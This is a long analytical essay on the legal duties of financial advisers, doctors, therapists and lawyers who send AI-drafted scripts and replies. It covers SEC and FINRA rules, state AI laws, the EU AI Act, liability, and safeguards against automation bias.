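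The fiduciary duty covers advice about account types, including a recommendation to open a managed account. The SEC expects the adviser to consider every type of account the firm offers and to tell the client if none is in her best interest. Here, that could mean sending her to another bank, which the firm's software is unlikely to suggest.

If the client had no plans to buy a house, the managed service might have suited her well. The adviser would still have recommended it without a reasonable belief that it suited her, though the SEC would be less likely to pursue a case in which nobody lost money. Good faith is only a partial defence, because one antifraud provision of the Act requires proof of a guilty state of mind, but simple negligence is enough to violate another. An adviser who sincerely trusted the script may still have been negligent.

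### The duty of loyalty

An investment adviser must eliminate, or fully and fairly disclose, every conflict of interest that might sway the advice "consciously or unconsciously", a phrase from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*. The phrase fits scripts well, since the employee on the phone may not know that the software ranked the managed service first because of its fee. The firm knows, or could find out, and it owes the duty as much as the employee does.

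The disclosure has to be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. In a case against the Robare Group, a Texas advisory firm, the SEC found that disclosing that the firm "may" receive certain compensation was inadequate because the firm already had an arrangement to receive it. By the same reasoning, a firm whose software already factors in the firm's revenue could not just tell clients that it "may" use technology that takes the firm's interests into account.

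A client may consent to a conflict implicitly by staying with the firm after receiving its brochure, a standard document that describes services, fees and conflicts. The SEC does not require the adviser to confirm that she understood it, but an adviser who should have known that she didn't cannot rely on her consent. When a conflict is too complex to explain to an ordinary client, the firm has to eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained. A ranking system could easily create such a conflict, because nobody can describe it to her in specific terms if nobody at the firm has worked out how much weight the system gives to revenue.

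Consent also does not excuse poor advice. Even if the client knows about the $3,000 and accepts it, the adviser must still reasonably believe that the service is right for her.

It is less clear whether the adviser must reveal that AI wrote the words. *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, treats openness about how a firm uses AI as essential to the duty of loyalty. That seems too broad for a script that an adviser has checked and agrees with, since clients have never had a right to know which colleague drafted a letter. But if nobody has checked the script, the client would surely want to know that she is not getting the adviser's own opinion.

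For the call to comply with both duties, the adviser would have needed roughly the following.

| | For the client with $300,000 |
|---|---|
| Known | When she needs the money, what else she owns and owes, and how large a loss she could bear |
| Checked | What the service invests in, its full cost, how fast she could withdraw, and whether a savings account would suit her better |
| Disclosed | That the firm earns $3,000 a year if she agrees, whether the adviser's pay depends on it, and whether the software takes revenue into account |
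| Recorded | Her answers, the reasons for the recommendation, the script, and any changes the adviser made to it |

US law requires investment advisers to keep written communications about their advice, but they have no general duty to write down why a recommendation suited the client. An AI-drafted reply leaves a copy when the adviser sends it, but talking points may leave no record of what the client heard. That is a problem for an adviser who checked the script's advice and later has to prove it.

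### Brokers, insurance agents and retirement plans

Brokers, who carry out trades for customers and often recommend them, must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, when they make recommendations to retail customers. A broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and may not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The broker must disclose conflicts, and the firm must also reduce some of them, such as pay incentives that favour one product, and eliminate time-limited sales contests for specific securities. Unlike an investment adviser's duty, a broker's duty usually ends with the recommendation, unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account.

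The regulation applies only to recommendations, and a firm might argue that its script only provides information. Regulators ask whether the customer could reasonably take the words as a call to act. The more closely a communication is tailored to one customer, the more likely regulators are to treat it as a recommendation. Scripts that use the customer's own records are therefore harder to present as general information than the standard lines brokers used to read.

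Many financial professionals hold both licences and can offer either kind of account. If our adviser holds both, they must consider a brokerage account as well as the managed service. Bobrow and Shulga write in *Preparing for the SEC's 2026 Exam* that examiners check this by pressing firms to explain why they recommended one type of account over the other.

The states are the main regulators of insurance agents. If the scripted recommendation were an annuity instead of a managed portfolio, most states would apply some version of a model regulation that their insurance commissioners revised in 2020. The agent must act in the consumer's best interest and record the basis for the recommendation in writing. But the model regulation creates no fiduciary duty, and it excludes the agent's commission from its definition of a material conflict of interest. The agent must disclose how they are paid,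 but has to estimate the amount only if the consumer asks.

The strictest rules cover workplace retirement plans. ERISA, a 1974 law, requires a plan fiduciary to act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough, because the law prohibits many self-interested transactions unless an exemption applies. If the $300,000 were in a former employer's plan, a fiduciary advisor who earned a fee by moving it would need an exemption, and the most widely used one requires written reasons for the move.

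A 1975 regulation treats advisors as fiduciaries only if, among other conditions, they advise regularly and both sides understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions. A single call about moving a pension often does not meet this test. In 2024 the Labor Department issued a rule that would have covered many such calls, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect. The department dropped its appeals in late 2025, which left the 1975 test in place.

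| Who reads the script | Main standard | Treatment of the firm's financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adviser | Fiduciary duty throughout the relationship | Eliminate it, or disclose it and obtain informed consent |
| Broker | Best interest at the time of the recommendation | Disclose it, and reduce or remove some incentives |
| Insurance agent selling an annuity | Best interest at the time of sale, without a fiduciary duty | Disclose the form of pay, which does not count as a material conflict |
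| Fiduciary of a workplace retirement plan | Prudence, and loyalty to members alone | Prohibited unless an exemption applies |

The unchecked script fails all four standards largely because the advisor reading it never found out what the client needed. The standards differ once the advisor has checked it. An accurate script that favours the firm's product could be acceptable from an insurance agent but illegal from a plan fiduciary. A firm that sends one set of scripts to staff with different licences has to write for the strictest standard or keep separate versions.

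### The rule that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), was meant to stop brokers and investment advisers from using predictive data analytics, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm at the investor's expense. The rule covered any algorithm, model, "correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that predicted or guided investment behaviour, according to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*.

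*SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (Swan and Appelman, 2025) explains that the withdrawn proposal would have required firms to evaluate each such technology for conflicts of interest. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or "neutralize" its effect. Disclosing the conflict to clients would not have been enough, which was the sharpest departure from existing law.

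Suppose a firm's software counts revenue when it scores actions, as in the earlier example, and so ranks a harmful action first. The proposal would have required the firm to correct the ranking, most simply by removing revenue from the score. Current law lets an investment adviser keep revenue in the score if it discloses this properly and relies on its staff to reject the harmful suggestion each time it appears.

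The best argument for the proposal is that disclosure does little to counter software's influence. Clients rarely read brochures closely, and in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment a warning and labels did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. A biased ranking also reaches thousands of clients at once. The rule would have required the firm to look for bias in advance instead of leaving each adviser to notice it during a call.

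Industry groups objected to the proposal's reach. Read literally, the definition could have covered a spreadsheet that projects retirement income. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents the annuity industry, argued that the proposal would impose "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", discourage innovation and make it harder to serve clients, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Critics also objected that the rule would override the long-standing principle that clients can accept a conflict once they understand it.

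The objection to the definition is convincing, but the case against the central requirement is weaker, because a firm can stop using its own revenue as a factor in a ranking and still keep the technology. A rule limited to software that ranks recommendations or drafts their wording would have addressed much of the criticism.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. It stated in its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that it did not intend to issue final rules and would have to issue a new proposal if it later decided to pursue them. The duty of loyalty still applies to a biased ranking, but no rule requires firms to examine each piece of software for bias.

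### Where regulators' attention has gone

Some lawyers expect the SEC to approach AI through the duty of care instead. Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026) predicts that examiners will spend less time on whether a tool considers the adviser's interests and more on whether the adviser "understood, tested and supervised the tool". As evidence, the firm cites speeches in which the director of the SEC's investment management division asked who is liable when AI output is wrong or misleading.

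The priorities that SEC examiners published in October 2026 only partly support this. Conflicts of interest remain at the top of their list for investment advisers. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that examiners plan to look at whether financial incentives undermine the impartiality of advice. The plan builds on a June 2026 alert about advisers who failed to disclose conflicts or described them misleadingly. Examiners will also test the substance of recommendations, including whether a product's costs, liquidity and time horizon fit the client. The duty of loyalty is therefore still a concern, but the examiners do not single out AI as a source of conflicts.

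On AI, the SEC's 2026 exam priorities stressed whether firms described their use of it truthfully. The 2027 priorities give more weight to how firms defend themselves against AI-enabled threats such as deepfake calls, according to the law firm MoFo's *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). Examiners also plan to use AI in their own work, which could help them find patterns across thousands of client files that no single adviser would see.

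The best-known enforcement cases leave the same gap, because none of them involved words that software wrote for an advisor. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million over charges that it had left known weaknesses in its investment models unfixed for years, an allegation closer to a failure of care.

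In an older and more instructive case, three Charles Schwab companies agreed in 2022 to pay $187 million over robo-advisor portfolios that held a large share of clients' money in cash. The SEC alleged that a Schwab bank profited by lending out the cash, even though Schwab's own analysis showed that holding it would lower clients' returns in most market conditions. Schwab had told clients that a disciplined method determined the amount of cash. It settled without admitting or denying the charges. If a script gave the same explanation, each adviser who read it to clients would be misleading them, probably without knowing it.

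A lack of cases about scripts would not mean that firms are complying. SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), although the agency's leadership does not measure success by the number of cases. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI.

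### Supervision and records at brokerages

Brokerages also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees about 3,200 firms and writes its own rules under the SEC's supervision. FINRA says its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. A firm must have a supervisory system that suits its business, whether a person or a program drafts its emails.

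FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, describes how firms might supervise their use of generative AI. They could test a model for accuracy and reliability before using it, then monitor and store its prompts and outputs. They could also record which version was in use and when, and have people regularly check the output for errors and bias. Without a record of versions, a firm investigating a complaint about last year's call may be unable to tell which version wrote the script.

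FINRA says firms "may want to consider" these practices, and its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that its observations on AI agents create no new requirements. A firm that keeps no log of prompts has not automatically broken a rule, but it might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable if the scripts turned out to be wrong.

FINRA lists a badly designed reward function, which teaches the system to increase something that harms investors, among the risks of AI agents. Persuasion tuning carries the same risk. FINRA's report for 2027 again calls for tighter controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

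The records a firm must keep depend partly on how FINRA classifies the AI output. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, notes that AI-generated content can be correspondence, retail communication or institutional communication, depending on its audience, and that each needs appropriate review and storage. Under FINRA's rules, written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a senior employee usually has to approve it before use. Material that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence, which firms can review afterwards, often by sampling.

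Those categories date from a time when a firm wrote one letter and sent it to many people. Software can now write 1,000 different emails that all give the same wrong explanation for a market fall. If each counts as correspondence because its wording is unique, nobody has to approve the explanation before clients read it. The categories don't cover a conversation based on talking points, because it isn't written communication, though Regulation Best Interest still covers any recommendation the broker makes in it. A firm could close most of this gap by approving the underlying explanation and then checking that individual scripts keep to it.

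### Britain and the European Union

British rules put more weight on results than the US standards, which mainly concern how the adviser reached each recommendation. Under the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the outcomes they actually get. A firm that uses scripts therefore has to compare what happened to clients who followed a recommendation with what they needed. This could reveal a flaw that no adviser would notice from individual calls. Britain has also banned commission from product providers on most retail investment advice since 2013, though a firm can still charge for its own services.

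In the European Union, an investment firm must assess whether its advice suits the client and give her a written statement of how the advice meets her objectives. The rules state that using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for that assessment. According to Venable, the EU's securities regulator takes the same view of AI. The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice, although Venable describes portfolio decisions as a high-risk use under the Act.

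Writing the statement would be a useful check on the advice in our case. An adviser would find it hard to explain why shares and bonds suit someone who needs her money in the spring, and might realize while writing that nobody had asked her when she needed it. That benefit disappears if the software also writes the statement, because it would produce a fluent explanation from the same incomplete file. The firm would then have a document stating that the advice was suitable when it was not.

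### Can advice have a reasonable basis if the adviser can't explain the script?

An adviser can use a script and still meet their fiduciary duty, provided that they have good reasons of their own for the advice. The law does not require them to explain why a language model chose one sentence over another, which nobody can fully do. Proskauer suggests that staff should be able to explain in plain terms what a tool does, what information it uses, where it fails and how they weigh its output against other analysis. They don't need to know computer science, but the fact that a model picked a stock is not a sufficient reason to recommend it.

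If a script recommends a savings account for the client with $300,000, the adviser can justify the recommendation without knowing how the software arrived at it. The client needs the money within months, cannot afford a loss, and can withdraw from the account at any time. These facts would give the advice a reasonable basis even if the software had picked the account at random.

Reading the explanation that comes with a script is not enough to investigate a recommendation. A model can supply a plausible reason for almost any product, and that reason may be unrelated to why the system ranked the product first. An adviser who finds the explanation sensible has learned only that the recommendation can be defended. This is a weak form of investigation, given how often professionals miss errors in AI output.

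The hard cases are those in which the adviser has no independent reasons for a recommendation. Suppose software with a long and accurate record predicts that a bond will default, and neither the adviser nor the software's makers can say why. Advisers have always relied on things they could not reproduce, such as credit ratings and analysts' forecasts. Venable likens using an untested AI system to relying on an outside analyst without checking them first. The comparison implies that an adviser could rely on a system that the firm had tested properly.

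US courts have faced a similar question about retirement-plan fiduciaries who rely on experts. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the fiduciary must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is justified in the circumstances. The case concerned a human valuer and does not bind an investment adviser who uses software, but its reasoning applies well to one. A track record can stand in for the software's qualifications, but it cannot make up for missing information. The script for the managed service fails the second requirement because the software had no information about the house.

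A stricter rule that let advisers pass on only what they can explain would also fail some clients, because advisers would have to ignore accurate warnings that came without reasons. In several of the medical experiments, doctors would have done better on average if they had accepted the AI's answers. It seems more sensible to require more independent support as the stakes rise. A reminder to review a bond needs very little, while advice to sell most of a portfolio needs reasons that the adviser can explain to the client.

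An adviser who has good reasons for a recommendation may still not have met the duty of loyalty. The firm's bond fund may suit a client, for example, but the software may have selected it over an equally suitable fund because the firm earns more from it. Nobody can disclose that conflict without knowing what the system was built to increase. The adviser cannot learn this from the script, so the firm has to find out from its engineers or vendor and tell its advisers.

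## What do other professions require, and who answers for a wrong script?

Rules for doctors, therapists and lawyers mostly allow AI-written text if a professional reviews it, and they hold that professional responsible for it. Few specify how thorough the review must be. When a wrong script causes harm, the employer and the software vendor may also have to pay damages, though the vendor has several ways to avoid paying. In experiments, people blamed doctors more for a mistake when the AI's advice had been right, which gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice even when they doubt it.

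### Doctors and therapists

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health. An email must begin with a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Lawmakers added this exemption while amending the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

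The law does not define "review". It does not require the provider to spend a minimum amount of time on the message, change anything in it or record what they checked. A doctor who only skims a message can therefore send it without the warning that an unread message must carry.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a label could make patients distrust a message their doctor had carefully corrected. But the law firm Sheppard Mullin reports concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and it advises providers to make sure their review does not become a rubber stamp.

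A second California law, added in September 2026, requires healthcare employers to take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). Lawmakers deleted an earlier requirement that employers also ensure no clinical decision rested solely on the AI's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). A clinic must therefore take reasonable steps to keep its doctors able to disagree with the software, but it doesn't have to show that they consider whether to disagree.

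The law covers AI that helps decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, and exempts communication that needs no professional judgment, such as reminders. It would probably cover a drafted reply that tells a patient whether to come in today. The bill's author knew that human review has limits and cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model.

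Illinois is stricter with therapists. Its 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets them use AI for administration and for tasks such as keeping notes, but they keep "full responsibility" for everything it produces. AI may write treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. It may not make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

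This law probably rules out some scripts even if a therapist checks every word. AI may draft a message about a changed appointment, but the permitted tasks exclude therapeutic communication, which the law defines broadly enough to include written reassurance. A drafted reply to a client who writes that she feels hopeless therefore seems to be prohibited, although the therapist would send it. A live prompt saying that the client sounds anxious would fall under the ban on detecting emotions. The law mentions neither kind of script, so a court might read it differently.

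California's legislature passed a bill on AI in therapy, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because he considered the restrictions too broad, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

### Lawyers

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared AI summaries of some contracts with the originals, and found them accurate, does not necessarily have to read the other contracts. This is more realistic than expecting someone to review everything, but a tool that summarises ordinary contracts well may still fail on an unusual one. Lawyers who charge by the hour may also bill for the time they spend reviewing a draft, though not for the time the AI saved, so they lose no money by checking properly.

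The opinion is guidance, and each state makes its own binding rules. California's new law on lawyers' use of AI, *SB 574* (GovBuddy, 2026), takes effect in 2027 (Maxwell, 2026, *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE*). It requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify what AI gives them, and it prohibits any citation in a court filing that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. Lawyers must also tell the court that they used AI, but the law does not require them to tell the client.

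Lawyers also may not "delegate the practice of law" to AI. A commentary in Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) raises the question of what "delegate" means. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a ban on fully handing over core work such as drafting briefs, so it is unclear whether a quick read before signing is enough. The rule on citations is much clearer, because a lawyer can look up a case and see whether it exists and supports the point. Judging whether the argument built on that case is good takes longer.

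### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of that bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act puts more of the burden on the maker and the employer than most of the American rules do. But awareness may achieve little, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training.

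None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The list leaves out investment advice and ordinary tools for lawyers, but includes systems that grade students, sort emergency patients by urgency or help judges interpret the law. Software that prompts a tutor during a lesson would probably not be subject to the duties unless it also assessed the student. Software that suggests diagnoses to doctors would often count as a medical device, but a tool that drafts replies to patients is harder to classify because much depends on the purpose its maker declares.

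| Rule | What it requires of the human review | Whether the client learns about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, patient messages | A licensed provider reads and reviews the message, or the message carries a label | Only if no licensed provider has reviewed it |
| California, clinical decisions | The employer preserves the provider's ability to use their own judgment | No duty in this law |
| Illinois, therapy | The therapist approves treatment plans, and AI stays out of therapeutic communication | In writing, with consent, if AI assists with a recorded session |
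| Bar association opinion | The lawyer verifies as much as the tool and task call for | If the client asks, or if AI will influence a significant decision |
| California, lawyers | The lawyer takes reasonable steps to verify, and personally checks citations in filings | The court does, but the law has no express duty to the client |
| EU, high-risk systems | A trained person is able to disregard or reverse the output | Yes, if a listed system helps decide something about them |

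### What is a signature worth?

A professional's signature on an AI draft may show that a competent person checked it, or only that the signer will take the blame. Most of the rules are written as if it shows both.

For *When AI Writes Back* (2025), Hu, Guo and colleagues interviewed 21 physicians who used Epic's AI-drafted replies at an academic health centre. Most had no ethical objection as long as they reviewed the drafts and controlled what went out in their name. One compared this to signing off on a reply by a resident, a doctor still in training. The comparison works for responsibility but less well for checking, because a physician can ask a resident how they reached a conclusion and learns over time which residents need watching. Another physician warned that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click".

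Suppose 3 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and at that rate 2 of every 100 signed messages would still contain a serious error. The review would still be worth doing, but patients who see their doctor's name and no AI label probably assume that it catches more than one error in three.

Professionals often have little time to check what AI writes. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI to write up their consultations. About 65% of them saw at least 26 patients a day, so checking for two minutes per patient would take at least 52 minutes. A third said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. The respondents were early adopters reporting on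 themselves, and they were checking notes on conversations they had just had, which is easier than checking a drafted reply.

None of the rules in the table limits how many drafts a person may approve in an hour. More time would not always help, because an advisor who receives a talking point without the holdings data behind it cannot check it. Their signature then establishes only who is to blame if the talking point is wrong.

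### Liability for one wrong reply

Suppose a real doctor in the United States sent the stomach-virus draft from Biro and colleagues' experiment, and the child, who actually had diabetic ketoacidosis, reached hospital a day late and suffered lasting harm. The family could sue the doctor, the doctor's employer and the AI vendor.

To win a claim against the doctor, the family would have to prove that the reply fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. The Medical Board of California (2026) applies the same standard to doctors who use AI. The doctor would have trouble blaming the software, because the signs were in the parent's message. The doctor could point out that 15 of the 20 physicians in the experiment also missed them, but this would not help much, because courts can find a common practice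 careless. The family would also have to show that a correct reply would have prevented the harm.

Doctors are usually safest legally when they follow accepted practice, whatever the AI recommends. But accepted practice may change, and once most doctors use AI for a task, a patient could argue that a doctor who ignored it was careless.

The doctor's employer would probably be liable as well. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself, but usually not for the negligence of independent contractors. California bars most hospitals from employing doctors directly, so the doctor's medical group might be liable there instead of the hospital. An employer can also be negligent itself, for example if it kept using the drafts after learning that they missed emergencies, or gave doctors far more drafts than they could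 read. The family would need internal records to prove this.

The claim against the vendor is the least certain. Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings. The vendor could reply that its software is a service, not a product, a point on which American courts have disagreed. Makers of prescription drugs can generally meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, and a vendor whose terms tell doctors to check every draft could also argue that the same rule should apply to it.

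Finally, the vendor could argue that the doctor's failure to correct the draft was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the vendor's mistake and the harm. California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. According to CalMatters, another California bill, AB 2575, would also have barred companies that develop or deploy clinical AI from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause. The nurses' union National Nurses United argued that these companies should not be able to scapegoat health workers. Opponents replied in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that AI only assists providers and does not make decisions about care.

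Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. In his message he objected to a different part of it and did not mention this one, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so vendors can still try the argument. It may fail, because courts generally do not treat a foreseeable later mistake as a superseding cause, and there is now good evidence that doctors miss errors in drafts.

European patients will have a clearer claim because a revised EU directive expressly counts software as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

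Contracts can move the loss again. A vendor's terms may cap what it owes the clinic at a year's fees, or require the clinic to indemnify the vendor, which means covering claims that others bring against it. Suppose the family wins $2 million and the court makes the vendor responsible for $800,000 of that. The contract does not bind the family, but if the clinic has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the clinic pays the $800,000 as well as its own share. A large hospital system may be able to refuse such terms, but a small practice probably can't.

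Clients of financial advisors have fewer options. In both Europe and the United States, product liability covers injury and property damage but generally not lost savings. Most American brokerage customers have also agreed to arbitrate disputes, so no jury will hear their case. If a client makes a bad investment because of a script, she will mostly have to seek compensation from the advisor and the firm, which owe her duties under financial law.

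### Whom people blame

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor received AI advice on the dose of a cancer drug, followed or rejected it, and harmed the patient. The advice was either the standard dose or an unusual one. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection. Jurors therefore seem to consider the AI's advice as well as accepted practice.

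Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if AI had spotted it, about half if the AI had missed it too, and slightly more than half if the radiologist had used no AI. Participants who learned how often the AI made mistakes tended to blame the radiologist less.

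Their judgment is not unreasonable, because if software could see the bleed, a careful radiologist perhaps should have. But a doctor has to decide before anyone knows whether the AI is right. Suppose that, after a patient is harmed, a doctor who followed the AI loses in court half the time and a doctor who overrode it loses three-quarters of the time. For the same risk of harm, overriding the AI would then make the doctor one and a half times as likely to lose a case. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would follow advice they thought was wrong unless overriding it cut the risk of harm by more than a third.

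Few doctors think only about lawsuits, most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and people reading a short description may judge differently from jurors who have heard both sides' experts. Still, the incentive could affect advisors who are unsure. Software that logs every draft strengthens that incentive, because a correct draft that the advisor deleted is good evidence for a client who sues. When an advisor rightly overrides a bad draft, nobody looks at the log because the client is not harmed.

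Employers can add to the pressure. The April 2026 version of AB 2575 would have stopped them from punishing health workers solely for overriding the AI or for relying on it, though workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that hospitals could not have acted against a worker even when a patient was harmed. That concern is fair for careless overrides, although the word "solely" might have let hospitals punish the carelessness. According to Nonalgorithmic, this protection was the part Newsom objected to, because it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards.

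### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver.

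One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light only showed whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the situation and made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. In another case, the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, the autopilot switched itself off during an emergency, and years of automated flying had left the pilots poorly prepared to handle it.

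An advisor who approves scripts may be in a similar position. They did not choose the software, cannot see how it ranks its suggestions and have too little time to check them, but their name is on the message. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found some support for the idea in an experiment on cars that share control with a driver. When both the driver and the car made a mistake, people blamed the driver more.

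Elish's cases are accidents she chose to illustrate her argument, so they cannot show how often what she describes happens. Malpractice cases may usually go differently, because injured patients have good reason to sue the employer, which has more money.

There is also a serious argument for holding the professional fully responsible. A client knows her doctor or advisor but can't find out which company wrote the software or who set its objective. If responsibility were divided, each party could blame the others, and the client might have to sue all of them to recover anything. Full responsibility also gives professionals a reason to check what they send and to refuse tools they can't check. Many of the physicians in Hu and colleagues' interviews placed the ethical responsibility with the user, not the AI.

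This argument is strong for a lawyer who runs her own practice, picks her software and decides how long to spend on a brief. It is weaker for an employee who would be disciplined for refusing the tool or falling behind. Blaming that employee more will not make them check better if the employer controls the time and the vendor controls the information.

The two positions could be reconciled by letting the client hold the professional fully responsible, and letting the professional and the employer recover part of the loss from whoever caused the error. California's new law on lawyers partly follows this approach. A lawyer who files an unverified citation is responsible for it, and except in unusual circumstances the law firm shares responsibility for any sanctions, so a firm that leaves its lawyers no time to check citations may have to pay for the resulting errors. The law does not extend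 that responsibility to the company that made the AI.

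## Which safeguards keep the advisor judging?

The most promising safeguard is for advisors to record their own view before they see the AI's, although doctors who did so still abandoned many correct answers. Reminding doctors of their responsibility raised their accuracy in one small trial, but only when the reminder appeared at the moment they disagreed with the AI. Software that withholds advice when its confidence is low has some support from a study of radiologists. Explanations often just increase agreement with the AI. Proposals to plant test errors, log overrides without penalty and limit caseloads rest on indirect evidence. Telling clients about the AI is right for other reasons but does little to protect the advisor's judgment.

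### Reminders of responsibility

Most rules on AI-written text hold the professional responsible for it, presumably to make them check it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether assigning responsibility has this effect in a study of 96 licensed hospital physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing exam, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could change their own diagnosis if the two differed. The researchers randomly divided the physicians into four groups of 24, which differed only in what they read about responsibility.

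Physicians who saw reminders of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed got 71.7% of the final diagnoses right, against 59.2% for those who read nothing about responsibility, a difference of 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Those who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

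The reminders cost almost nothing, and the result suggests that a firm gains little from a policy document saying that advisors answer for their scripts. But the reminded physicians also agreed with ChatGPT and changed their diagnoses more often than the group without a statement, so some of their improvement probably came from accepting good advice. Liu and Wu give accuracy for all ten cases together, so their trial does not show whether reminders help physicians reject bad advice. They also warn that people may stop noticing the reminders over time.

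General warnings have had mixed results. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians trained in AI still followed planted errors, and warnings made no difference to people who wrote with a slanted assistant. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments with a medical setting that warnings reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias.

### Recording one's own view first

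Software can point out a disagreement only if the advisor has recorded a view. Suppose the advisor of the client with $300,000 has to write one line before opening the brief, such as "Leave in cash, ask about next house." The advisor can then compare the three bond funds with that line, and is less likely to start from the script's options. The firm also gets a record of both views, and once it knows which was right, it can calculate how often advisors abandon good answers.

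*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who answered before seeing an AI's analysis with those who answered after. The 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Forty-three answered each case using ordinary reference sources, gave that answer to a customised version of GPT-4, and then revised or kept their answer. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two views and critique each diagnosis.

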